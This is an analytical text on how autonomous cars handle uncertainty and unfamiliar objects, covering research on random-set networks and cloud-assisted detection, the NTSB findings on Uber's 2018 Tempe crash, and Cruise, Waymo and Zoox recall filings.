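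*N* classes give $2^N$ possible sets, including the empty set, which would mean "none of these". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the method, explains that training never assigns belief to the empty set because a closed list of classes provides no examples of it. A random-set network's output can therefore show uncertainty between known classes, but not that an object belongs to none of them.

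Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a network on a driverless car that races in a student competition. The network uses a camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right. A separate detector finds the coloured cones that mark the track.

The researchers used 735 images for training and validation and 184 for testing. They kept another 268 images, which showed randomly placed cones, fallen cones or confusing turns, out of training.

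| Model | Accuracy, seven layouts | Accuracy, straight, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian network | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| Random-set network | 75.5% | 87.5% |

The random-set network was the most accurate, but it got about a quarter of the seven-way choices wrong. Manchingal and colleagues also say its entropy was clearly higher on the confusing images than on ordinary ones. They support this with a plot of the two distributions but don't give an error rate for telling the two kinds of image apart.

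The car then used the entropy to scale the speed its planner requested. The thresholds must be in bits (base-2 logarithms), because the entropy of seven classes can't exceed 1.95 nats. The last column of the table shows how many equally likely layouts would produce each response.

| Entropy, bits | Speed | Even split among |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of the request | Up to 4 layouts |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | – |
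| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 5 layouts |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 6 layouts |
| 2.6 or more | Full stop | 7 layouts |

These thresholds are so high that the car would continue at full speed even if the network were evenly split between a hard left and a hard right, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. When the network mistook a hard right for an easy left, its average entropy was 2.31, which reduces the speed to 80%. When it made the less serious error of mistaking a hard right for a medium right, the average was 2.45, which reduces the speed to 60%.

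On a normal course, the car closely followed the speed the planner requested for about 35 seconds. Between 50 and 80 seconds, on tighter or more ambiguous sections, entropy repeatedly rose above 2.6 and the speed command sometimes fell almost to zero. On a course with random and fallen cones, entropy was often above 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the speed command stayed well below the planner's request.

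The test shows that uncertainty can control the speed of a real car in real time. It took place on test tracks, and the unfamiliar layouts were absent from training but used familiar cones. A fallen cone is a known object in an odd pose, which is covariate shift, so the test provides little evidence about how the car would respond to an unseen type of vehicle. Manchingal and colleagues report one speed trace per course, with no crash rates or repeated laps, so their results can't establish that the slower car was safer. Some of the near-stops on the normal course may have been false alarms.

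### Sending uncertain objects to a larger model

Chen and colleagues tested a different response in the CARLA simulator. Their system, SIGMA, runs a fast detector and planner in the car and larger models in the cloud.

1. The onboard detector flags an object as possibly unknown if its confidence is below a threshold.
2. The planner treats the object as an obstacle and calculates the cost of the best path around it. The cost rises with departures from the intended path and with strong or abrupt control inputs.
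3. The system simulates other plausible versions of the scene and calculates the cost of the best path in each. The average relative saving is the expected planning gain.
4. It contacts the cloud only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of doing so, and the reply should arrive in time.
5. The cloud models identify the object and recommend keeping the lane or moving left or right. The onboard planner checks the suggested path and keeps control of the car.

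If the cautious path costs 100 and three simulated scenes cost 100, 80 and 60, the savings are 0%, 20% and 40%, so the expected gain is 20%. If all three cost 100, more information wouldn't change the driving, and the car doesn't contact the cloud. The simulated scenes in the published formula vary the positions of obstacles but not their identities, so the formula doesn't directly measure the value of learning that an object is an auto-rickshaw and may turn.

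Chen and colleagues withheld 11 of their 49 kinds of object from the onboard detector's training, five for choosing the confidence threshold and six for the final test. They chose a threshold of 0.8 because it gave the highest sum of two shares: unseen objects scoring below it and known objects scoring above it. On the test set, the detector flagged 61% of unseen objects and passed 89% of known ones.

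The researchers then compared SIGMA with a car that used only its onboard models and with one that contacted the cloud at fixed intervals. The table gives average finish times in seconds.

| Scene | Onboard only | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four static unseen objects, 6 m/s | 25.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| No unseen objects, 3 m/s | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| One static unseen object, 3 m/s | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
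| Two static unseen objects, 3 m/s | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |
| Crossroads with an unseen moving vehicle | Always failed | 23.4 | 17.3 |

In the first scene, SIGMA contacted the cloud twice, while the fixed schedule contacted it four times. In the slower scenes, SIGMA had the highest success rate, more than 6% above the next best. Each of those settings had only 30 runs, so two runs could account for that gap.

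The crossroads scene most resembles the auto-rickshaw problem. The unseen objects were a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck, Tesla's angular pickup. The onboard-only car treated both as obstacles and couldn't find a workable path through the turn. With fixed intervals, the car followed the Cybertruck to the goal. SIGMA contacted the cloud again while following the truck, then overtook it.

The objects were withheld only from the onboard model's training. The cloud detector had trained on all 49 kinds, so the experiment shows the benefit of contacting a model already trained on the object. It didn't test objects that were new to both models. The cloud detector may also have trained on the test images, because its 15,107 training samples equal the total in the onboard model's training, validation and test sets.

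### False alarms

Chen and colleagues' rule for choosing the threshold gives equal weight to errors on known and unseen objects, but a car on the road meets far more known ones. Suppose ten objects in a million are unseen, and a detector flags 5% of known objects and 40% of unseen ones. It would miss six unseen objects and give four true warnings and about 50,000 false ones, so only about one warning in 12,500 would be true. At the rates from Chen and colleagues' test, it would give about six true warnings and 110,000 false ones. For half its warnings to be true while it still caught four unseen objects, the detector could flag only four of the nearly one million known objects.

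If a car passes 100 objects a mile, as in the earlier example, 50,000 false warnings per million objects works out to five a mile. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the fleet drives over four million miles a week, with about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. At that mileage, the detector would produce 20 million false warnings a week. If agents had to review them all, they would have about two seconds for each, working without breaks.

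Tracking an object over time can remove most false warnings if the errors in different frames are independent. Suppose the 5% and 40% apply to each frame, the car tracks every object for ten frames, and it responds only to objects flagged in at least five. False warnings fall from 50,000 to about 64, while the expected number of true ones falls only from 4 to 3.7. But a detector that flags a car for its unusual paintwork may do so in all ten frames, and if every error repeats in this way, tracking removes no false warnings.

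Combining frames can also add uncertainty. Vogt and colleagues saved computation by running dropout once on each of several successive frames instead of several times on one. Nine runs on a single frame gave an average uncertainty of 0.035, but one run on each of nine frames gave 0.065, because the scene had changed between frames.

Checking whether an object is relevant to the planned path reduces interruptions. It doesn't make the remaining warnings more reliable unless unseen objects are more likely than known ones to be in the way. Like Taha and colleagues' danger zone, it can also miss an auto-rickshaw about to turn into the lane.

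A second sensor helps only if it measures something that separates false warnings from true ones. Lidar can show that a warning about a shadow or a picture on a billboard is false, because it detects nothing solid where the object appears to be. That test doesn't work for a false warning about an unusual car, since the car is solid too. The system would instead have to check whether the object's measured shape fits its label.

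The table combines these steps using invented rates: a tenth of the false warnings and all of the true ones persist over time, one object in 20 is near the planned path, and the shape check removes 90% of the remaining false warnings and half of the true ones.

| After each step | False warnings | True warnings | False per true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |
| Tracking | 5,000 | 4 | 1,250 |
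| Relevance to the path | 250 | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| Shape check | 25 | 0.1 | 250 |

The car would now have one false warning every 400 miles instead of five per mile. That may be tolerable if the car only slows slightly each time, but not if it brakes hard on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Suppressing the braking, as Uber did on its test cars to avoid false alarms, also delays the response to real hazards.

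### Avoiding obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid many of these false alarms by checking for solid objects in its path without classifying them as familiar or unfamiliar. A parked car and an abandoned sofa both block the lane, so the planner can treat them alike.

Lidar measures the distance to surfaces, and radar also measures how fast they move towards or away from the car. An occupancy map divides the surroundings into cells and combines these measurements over time to estimate the probability that each cell is filled. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, and a lidar return from it is four times as likely when the cell is filled as when it is empty. One return raises the probability to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to 98.5%, provided the errors are independent.

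An occupancy map largely prevents collisions with large static objects, as long as the sensors detect them early enough for the car to stop. It is less reliable for thin or low objects, which return few laser points, and it can make the car brake needlessly for a plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust. Radar has particular difficulty with stationary objects because bridges and road signs also produce strong stationary echoes.

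The map doesn't predict how an unknown object will move. The car can measure the object's current speed and assume that the object will continue in the same direction, but this assumption fails if, for example, the object is an auto-rickshaw that turns across the lane. A correct label helps because it narrows the range of likely movements.

If an object has no label, the planner could allow for every movement that seems physically possible. A stationary object that might accelerate at 3 m/s² in any direction could be 1.5 metres from where it started after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. The three-second circle covers the full width of most ordinary streets. A planner that kept clear of it could not pass a rubbish bin, even though the bin is very unlikely to move. If the planner assumed that all unknown stationary objects stay put, it could pass the bin, but it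 would also drive close to a parked auto-rickshaw that was about to pull out.

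## The investigation of the Tempe crash

Uber's self-driving test cars treated any object they couldn't identify as stationary. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Hers was probably the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020).

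The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, eight radars, a roof-mounted lidar and its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. The ADS was driving the car at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. It reported no sensor or system failures, so the crash illustrates the design hazards that ISO 21448 covers.

### The last six seconds

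The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels and predictions that the ADS recorded for Herzberg. The first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
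| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

"Other" and "unknown" are the same category. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also lists the classification as "other" at 1.5 seconds before impact.

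When radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 metres ahead of the car, where the road widens for left-turn lanes. From there she walked across the lane next to the car's and into the car's path. The ADS first planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact. It predicted that she would stay still and planned to pass to her right. But she was walking to the right, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

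The ADS then delayed braking for one second. It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### From changing labels to wrong predictions

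The ADS predicted an object's path using the typical goal of its class and the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to follow the lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, for example from "vehicle" to "other", the ADS stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new, even if the sensors had been following it for seconds. Ryan and colleagues (2024) connect this loss of position history directly to the missing collision warning in *What's my role?*.

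The width of the lanes implies that Herzberg moved about 9 metres sideways in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. She therefore moved about 1.6 metres towards the car's lane between the labels at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds. A tracker that kept both positions instead of discarding them could have used them to predict that she would enter that lane about three seconds later, just ahead of the car.

The ADS assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It treated the object as a possible obstacle only if that spot was directly in the car's path. When Herzberg was classified as "other" while still in the next lane, the ADS therefore planned as if it could safely drive past her at full speed.

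The ADS mispredicted her path even when it hadn't erased all of her history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her label had stayed the same just long enough for the ADS to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The lane-following goal probably dominated the prediction because the ADS had so few positions to use. The record doesn't show whether a longer history would have corrected the prediction while the label was still wrong.

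Even if the ADS had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted the crossing. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it didn't assign them a goal of crossing. It might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

The analysis in the NTSB's final report states that the ADS could identify pedestrians and only failed to predict that they might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* goes further than the NTSB's analysis and claims that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near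 a crosswalk. The NTSB's wording can be read this way because both of its reports attribute the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk.

### Uncertainty that the planner didn't use

Uber's system had a label for unknown objects and applied it to Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, when gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. The repeated label changes also suggested that her classification was uncertain. Because of this uncertainty about what she was, the prediction software made a definite forecast that she wouldn't move.

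The crash is therefore weak evidence that cars need better detectors of unfamiliar objects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, cites it as one reason to combine OOD detection with a conservative fallback. An OOD detector could have flagged Herzberg as unfamiliar, but under Uber's rules the car would still have treated her as a stationary object in another lane. The crash is much stronger evidence for the fallback, because the car had no cautious response to the label it already produced.

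Such systems often change an object's label. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a roadside classifier also switched between classes while its estimate of an object's size was still growing. But when the researchers gave each tracked object the label it had in most frames, 47 of 48 labels were correct. This method couldn't have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because the car never classified her as one. Keeping one track through the label changes would still have preserved the evidence that she was moving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a Cruise robotaxi also classified a pedestrian only intermittently in a 2023 crash.

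Some safety engineers asked why a car should classify objects before avoiding them. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, Driscoll (2019) proposed two classes: things that are dangerous to hit, and things light enough to hit safely, such as blown snow or plastic bags. This would have put Herzberg in the right class at once. But Peter Ladkin, whose message Driscoll was answering, pointed out that she wasn't in the car's lane when lidar first detected her, so the car also needed to know which way she was moving. The ADS kept restarting its trajectories for her, so it couldn't apply a rule that any object on a collision course matters, whatever it is.

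The NTSB's reports don't establish that Herzberg was an unseen object. They don't describe the training data, so they don't show whether it included people pushing bicycles or people crossing at night. The system had classes for pedestrians and bicycles, and "pedestrian" was the right label for her, so if the training data contained no one like her, that would be covariate shift, not semantic shift. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so its logs probably included people crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber may not have trained the system on those recordings.

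The cause of the changing labels is also unclear. The NTSB published no class probabilities, and some of the system's uncertainty may have been aleatoric, because it was dark, Herzberg was far away at first, and she becomes visible in the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert when it began.

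If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after that, it braked. If it couldn't, it only sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This concern was reasonable, because false warnings can easily outnumber true ones. Ladkin noted that needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, but the NTSB doesn't attribute any of those collisions to false alarms.

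The second lost to suppression probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, its brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph.

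The Volvo's own emergency braking might have performed better than Uber's system. Uber's system switched it off during self-driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17, its emergency braking slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research gave broadly similar results. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

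### The operator and the company

Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

The Board says the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It finds that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The Board attributes all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired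 by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had switched from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the actions of both the automated driving system and the operator as symptoms of Uber's ineffective safety culture.

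The Board did not include classification in the probable cause, but in a separate finding it faulted Uber for not adequately managing the expected risks of its system's limitations, including the system's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The Board expected a system under development to make such mistakes, so it focused on the lack of other safeguards. Its investigations don't assign legal blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because it left important questions of liability untested.

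### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. After making these changes, it resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A new label erased the object's history | The ADS keeps using all earlier positions | Prediction |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | The ADS treats such a crossing as a possible goal | Prediction |
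| The ADS suppressed emergency braking for one second | It no longer does so | Braking |
| The ADS didn't brake hard if a crash was unavoidable | It brakes to reduce the impact | Braking |
| Deceleration could change by up to 5 m/s³ | The limit is 20 m/s³ | Braking |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off during self-driving | It stays on, and Uber's radars use a different frequency | Backup system |
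| One operator, with rare checks of the video | Two operators, and a camera that triggers an alert if the driver looks away | Operations |

All of these except the last are changes to the system's design, and none adds training examples. The NTSB doesn't mention changing the assumption that "other" objects stand still, but keeping the history would at least give the ADS evidence that an unidentified object was moving.

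At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. This is plausible, since a car travelling at 45 mph can stop within 88 metres by braking at about 2.3 m/s².

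The rules in the table don't explain why the new software would label her correctly. Uber had also changed how the ADS combines data from its sensors and made other changes that the NTSB doesn't list, possibly including retraining. The NTSB's automation report describes the test as a simulation of the sensor data from the crash. If so, the data were good enough to identify her at 4.5 seconds, and better software or training could have reduced at least some of the old system's uncertainty.

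However, these are Uber's own results for a crash that its engineers had already studied in detail. They don't show how the software would handle a different person in a different place, or how often it would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph. Uber told the NTSB that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

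## Recall reports from robotaxi fleets

The NTSB could list every label that Uber's system gave Elaine Herzberg because it investigated the Tempe crash and had the car's data. Robotaxi companies' recall filings are less detailed, but they do record which situations led the companies to change their software. In the two best-described collisions, the software wrongly predicted how a vehicle would move.

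### What a recall filing contains

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, its cause, the risk, the sequence of events and the remedy.

A company that owns a robotaxi fleet can carry out a recall without bringing the cars to a garage. It can send new software to every car, sometimes weeks before it files the recall report, or restrict where the cars drive. The number of recalled vehicles includes every car with the affected software, even those that have never failed. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled 300 vehicles after one collision.

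The company writes its own recall report. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its own version of the filing on that collision, lists the director of communications as the company's representative and describes the crash as an "anomalous occurrence". When NHTSA acknowledges a filing, it largely restates what the company reported. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA asks Waymo to check the summary against the company's records. But the agency does insist on some information, and when Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads without a final remedy, NHTSA required an amended report that described one.

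The form has no field for training data, and neither Cruise nor Waymo volunteers information about it. Both companies entered "NR", for "not reported", as the cause of their 2023 collisions, and Waymo left that field empty in its 2026 filings on floods and construction zones. Readers can therefore learn from a filing that a car hit a bus and that the company then changed the software, but not whether the training data lacked such buses, what label and confidence the classifier gave this one, or whether the engineers retrained anything.

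Recall reports don't include harmless errors. If a robotaxi labels an auto-rickshaw "car" and follows it safely, the company has no defect to report. Recalls therefore can't be used to estimate how often unseen objects cause perception errors in a fleet.

### The bus with a hidden front

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Such a bus has two rigid sections with a flexible joint between them, so the front can turn while the rear still points another way. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives this sequence:

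1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the ADS perceived both sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus began to slow down.
4. The ADS inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. It therefore started braking too late.

The software gave more weight to its forecast for the part of the bus it could no longer see than to the part nearest the car, which was slowing down. Uber's system had made nearly the opposite mistake by discarding Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label.

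A short delay in braking can make a crash unavoidable. In an invented example, the car is 8 metres behind the bus, both are travelling at 8 m/s, and the bus brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². If the car starts braking half a second after the bus, gentle braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If it waits two seconds, it needs 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release on 12 January, 70 days before the crash. It updated every car on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed the report on 3 April. The fault began with a particular release, so a long-standing lack of bus pictures probably does not explain it, although the release could have included a retrained model. Two days is also very little time to collect and label new examples. The engineers may have changed a rule or restored older code, but Cruise describes the remedy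 only as a new release.

### The pickup behind the tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were at a significant steering angle. That would be the pickup's front axle, the one that steers. The pickup therefore stayed out to one side at an angle instead of following in line behind the tow truck.

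The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane, and part of the pickup was in the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

Waymo describes the fault as a possible incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion but doesn't disclose what the ADS predicted. The ADS may have expected the pickup to swing back into line and leave the lane clear. That expectation could easily lead to a collision, because a 5.5-metre pickup held at a constant angle of 20 degrees takes up about 1.9 metres more width than its front alone.

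Both cars ran the same driving system, so the second car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Both collisions also involved the same unusual tow, so they provide limited evidence about towed vehicles in general.

Waymo began installing a software update nine days after the collisions and finished just over a month after them, on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, on 16 February. The filing gives the date of Waymo's decision to report as 7 February 2023, but the year is evidently an error for 2024, since that date is ten months before the collisions.

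### Known vehicles with unexpected movements

Neither company mentions a wrong label. Buses and pickups are ordinary vehicles on American roads, so these were probably known kinds of object in unusual arrangements, which is covariate shift. The classifier could have correctly labeled the pickup "truck" with 98% confidence. An OOD detector that monitored only the classifier might then have raised no alarm, and the car could still have hit the pickup.

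The problem may instead have been in the prediction software. A model that forecasts movement also has epistemic uncertainty, because its training may not have prepared it to predict where a vehicle will go, even when the label is correct. An ensemble of such models might give different positions for the pickup two seconds later, and the planner could respond by leaving more room. The forecasts might not differ, though, if every model had been trained only on trailers that follow neatly behind. The filings don't reveal whether either ADS estimated this kind of uncertainty.

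"Pickup" is a correct label for a pickup towed backwards at an angle, but it doesn't give the planner enough information about how the vehicle will move. One could still argue that this is a new kind of object, since engineers could define a class for badly aligned towed vehicles, and the training data might well contain no examples of it.

It is modestly encouraging that engineers had new software in cars within days or weeks of learning about a specific failure. But the conclusion that Cruise's problem would not recur comes from Cruise itself, and neither filing includes test results. We also don't know what the engineers changed, so we can't count either fix as evidence that adding training examples works.

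### Floods, smoke and hand signals

The 2026 recalls mostly involve whole situations instead of a single oddly moving vehicle. Waymo describes two of them in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* covers a recall by Zoox, another robotaxi company. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the two from November.

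| Month and company | Situation | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Waymo | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop |
| June, Waymo | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Entered the zones and drove at speed |
| July, Zoox | Heavy smoke | 105 | Entered a fire scene, then braked hard |
| November, Waymo | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes |
| November, Waymo | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped |

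The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The ADS detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. As in the Uber crash, the system had some warning, but its planned response was inadequate. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These restrictions reduce how often cars encounter floods but do not improve how the software handles them. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

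The Zoox car encountered smoke on 20 June from a fire in a traffic lane that had not yet been marked off with cones. It entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it in reverse, and responders put out cones. Zoox said that this was its only such incident and that the update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", so its software could already detect smoke to some extent.

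The hand-signal recall concerns a crash on 8 May. The fullest account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a mocking article from a minor car site. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees on the main point. An officer signalled the Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

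The car's mistake was to stop following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. It had responded correctly before that, so a missing class for police officers can't explain the crash. Cruise's car had instead relied too much on an assumption about something hidden. A rule that makes software remember hidden objects for longer might help in the officer's case but worsen the problem Cruise's car had with the bus.

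This fix took much longer than the ones in 2023. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September, four months after the crash, and The Straits Times reports that it finished on 6 November.

### Closed lanes after the June remedy

Waymo's freeway recalls allow a rare comparison of a fleet before and after a remedy. The June filing lists 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures better.

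On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the ADS failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the priority was the problem, better recognition alone wouldn't have helped, because the ADS could have recognised the zone and still put another hazard first.

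The filing doesn't describe what such a ride can be like for passengers. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade describes a trip in May when his Waymo car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police pursued it. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The report doesn't establish whether theirs was one of the seven cars in the filing.

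Waymo suspended freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. It described the remedy when it amended the filing on 2 July. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned construction and made more remote assistance available.

A useful uncertainty estimate should make a car respond cautiously, for example by slowing down when it might be in a construction zone. But a car that confidently classifies a closed lane as open will continue at full speed.

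Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Citing the November filing, Rivers reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. So the behaviour that the June recall was meant to stop happened again at least three months after the whole driverless fleet had the new software.

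The November recall may not involve exactly the same defect as the June recall. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because its other cars couldn't then drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, and the published accounts don't identify which cars entered the closed lanes. "Closed freeway lanes" may also include closures that the June software wasn't designed to recognise. But California's regulator saw a continuing problem and banned Waymo from the state's freeways over "recurring incursions" into active construction zones.

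It is harder to tell whether the remedy reduced the problem. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The incident rates could still be very different, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had a larger fleet by the autumn. Nobody outside the company can calculate how much the software improved without the number of freeway miles driven or, better, the number of closures the cars passed. The incidents also came in clusters, with seven cars on one day in May, so several may have involved the same closure.

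In November, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide while it worked on another remedy. According to The Straits Times, the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo has had a similar problem with stopped school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or were about to, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded away its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

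### Unseen objects and unfamiliar scenes

A robotaxi company can expect its cars to encounter cones, closure signs, police officers and school buses. The accounts of these recalls don't identify any object for which the software had no class. If anything was unfamiliar, it was the scene, where familiar objects together meant that the usual rules of driving no longer applied.

A detector that scores objects separately can easily miss a lane closure. Each cone may closely resemble the cones in the training data, and the tarmac behind it looks like any other tarmac. The planner needs to work out that a row of cones closes the lane, and keep treating the lane as closed even when a gap between two cones is wide enough to drive through.

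An incident in California shows that a person can handle an unfamiliar scene better than the software. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. A Waymo car tried to get past one on a freeway and, according to Rivers, briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked its way.

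Hogan was also confused by his first rolling roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He hadn't learned what the manoeuvre meant, but his uncertainty was enough to make him cautious. This is one driver's recollection, and others may have reacted differently.

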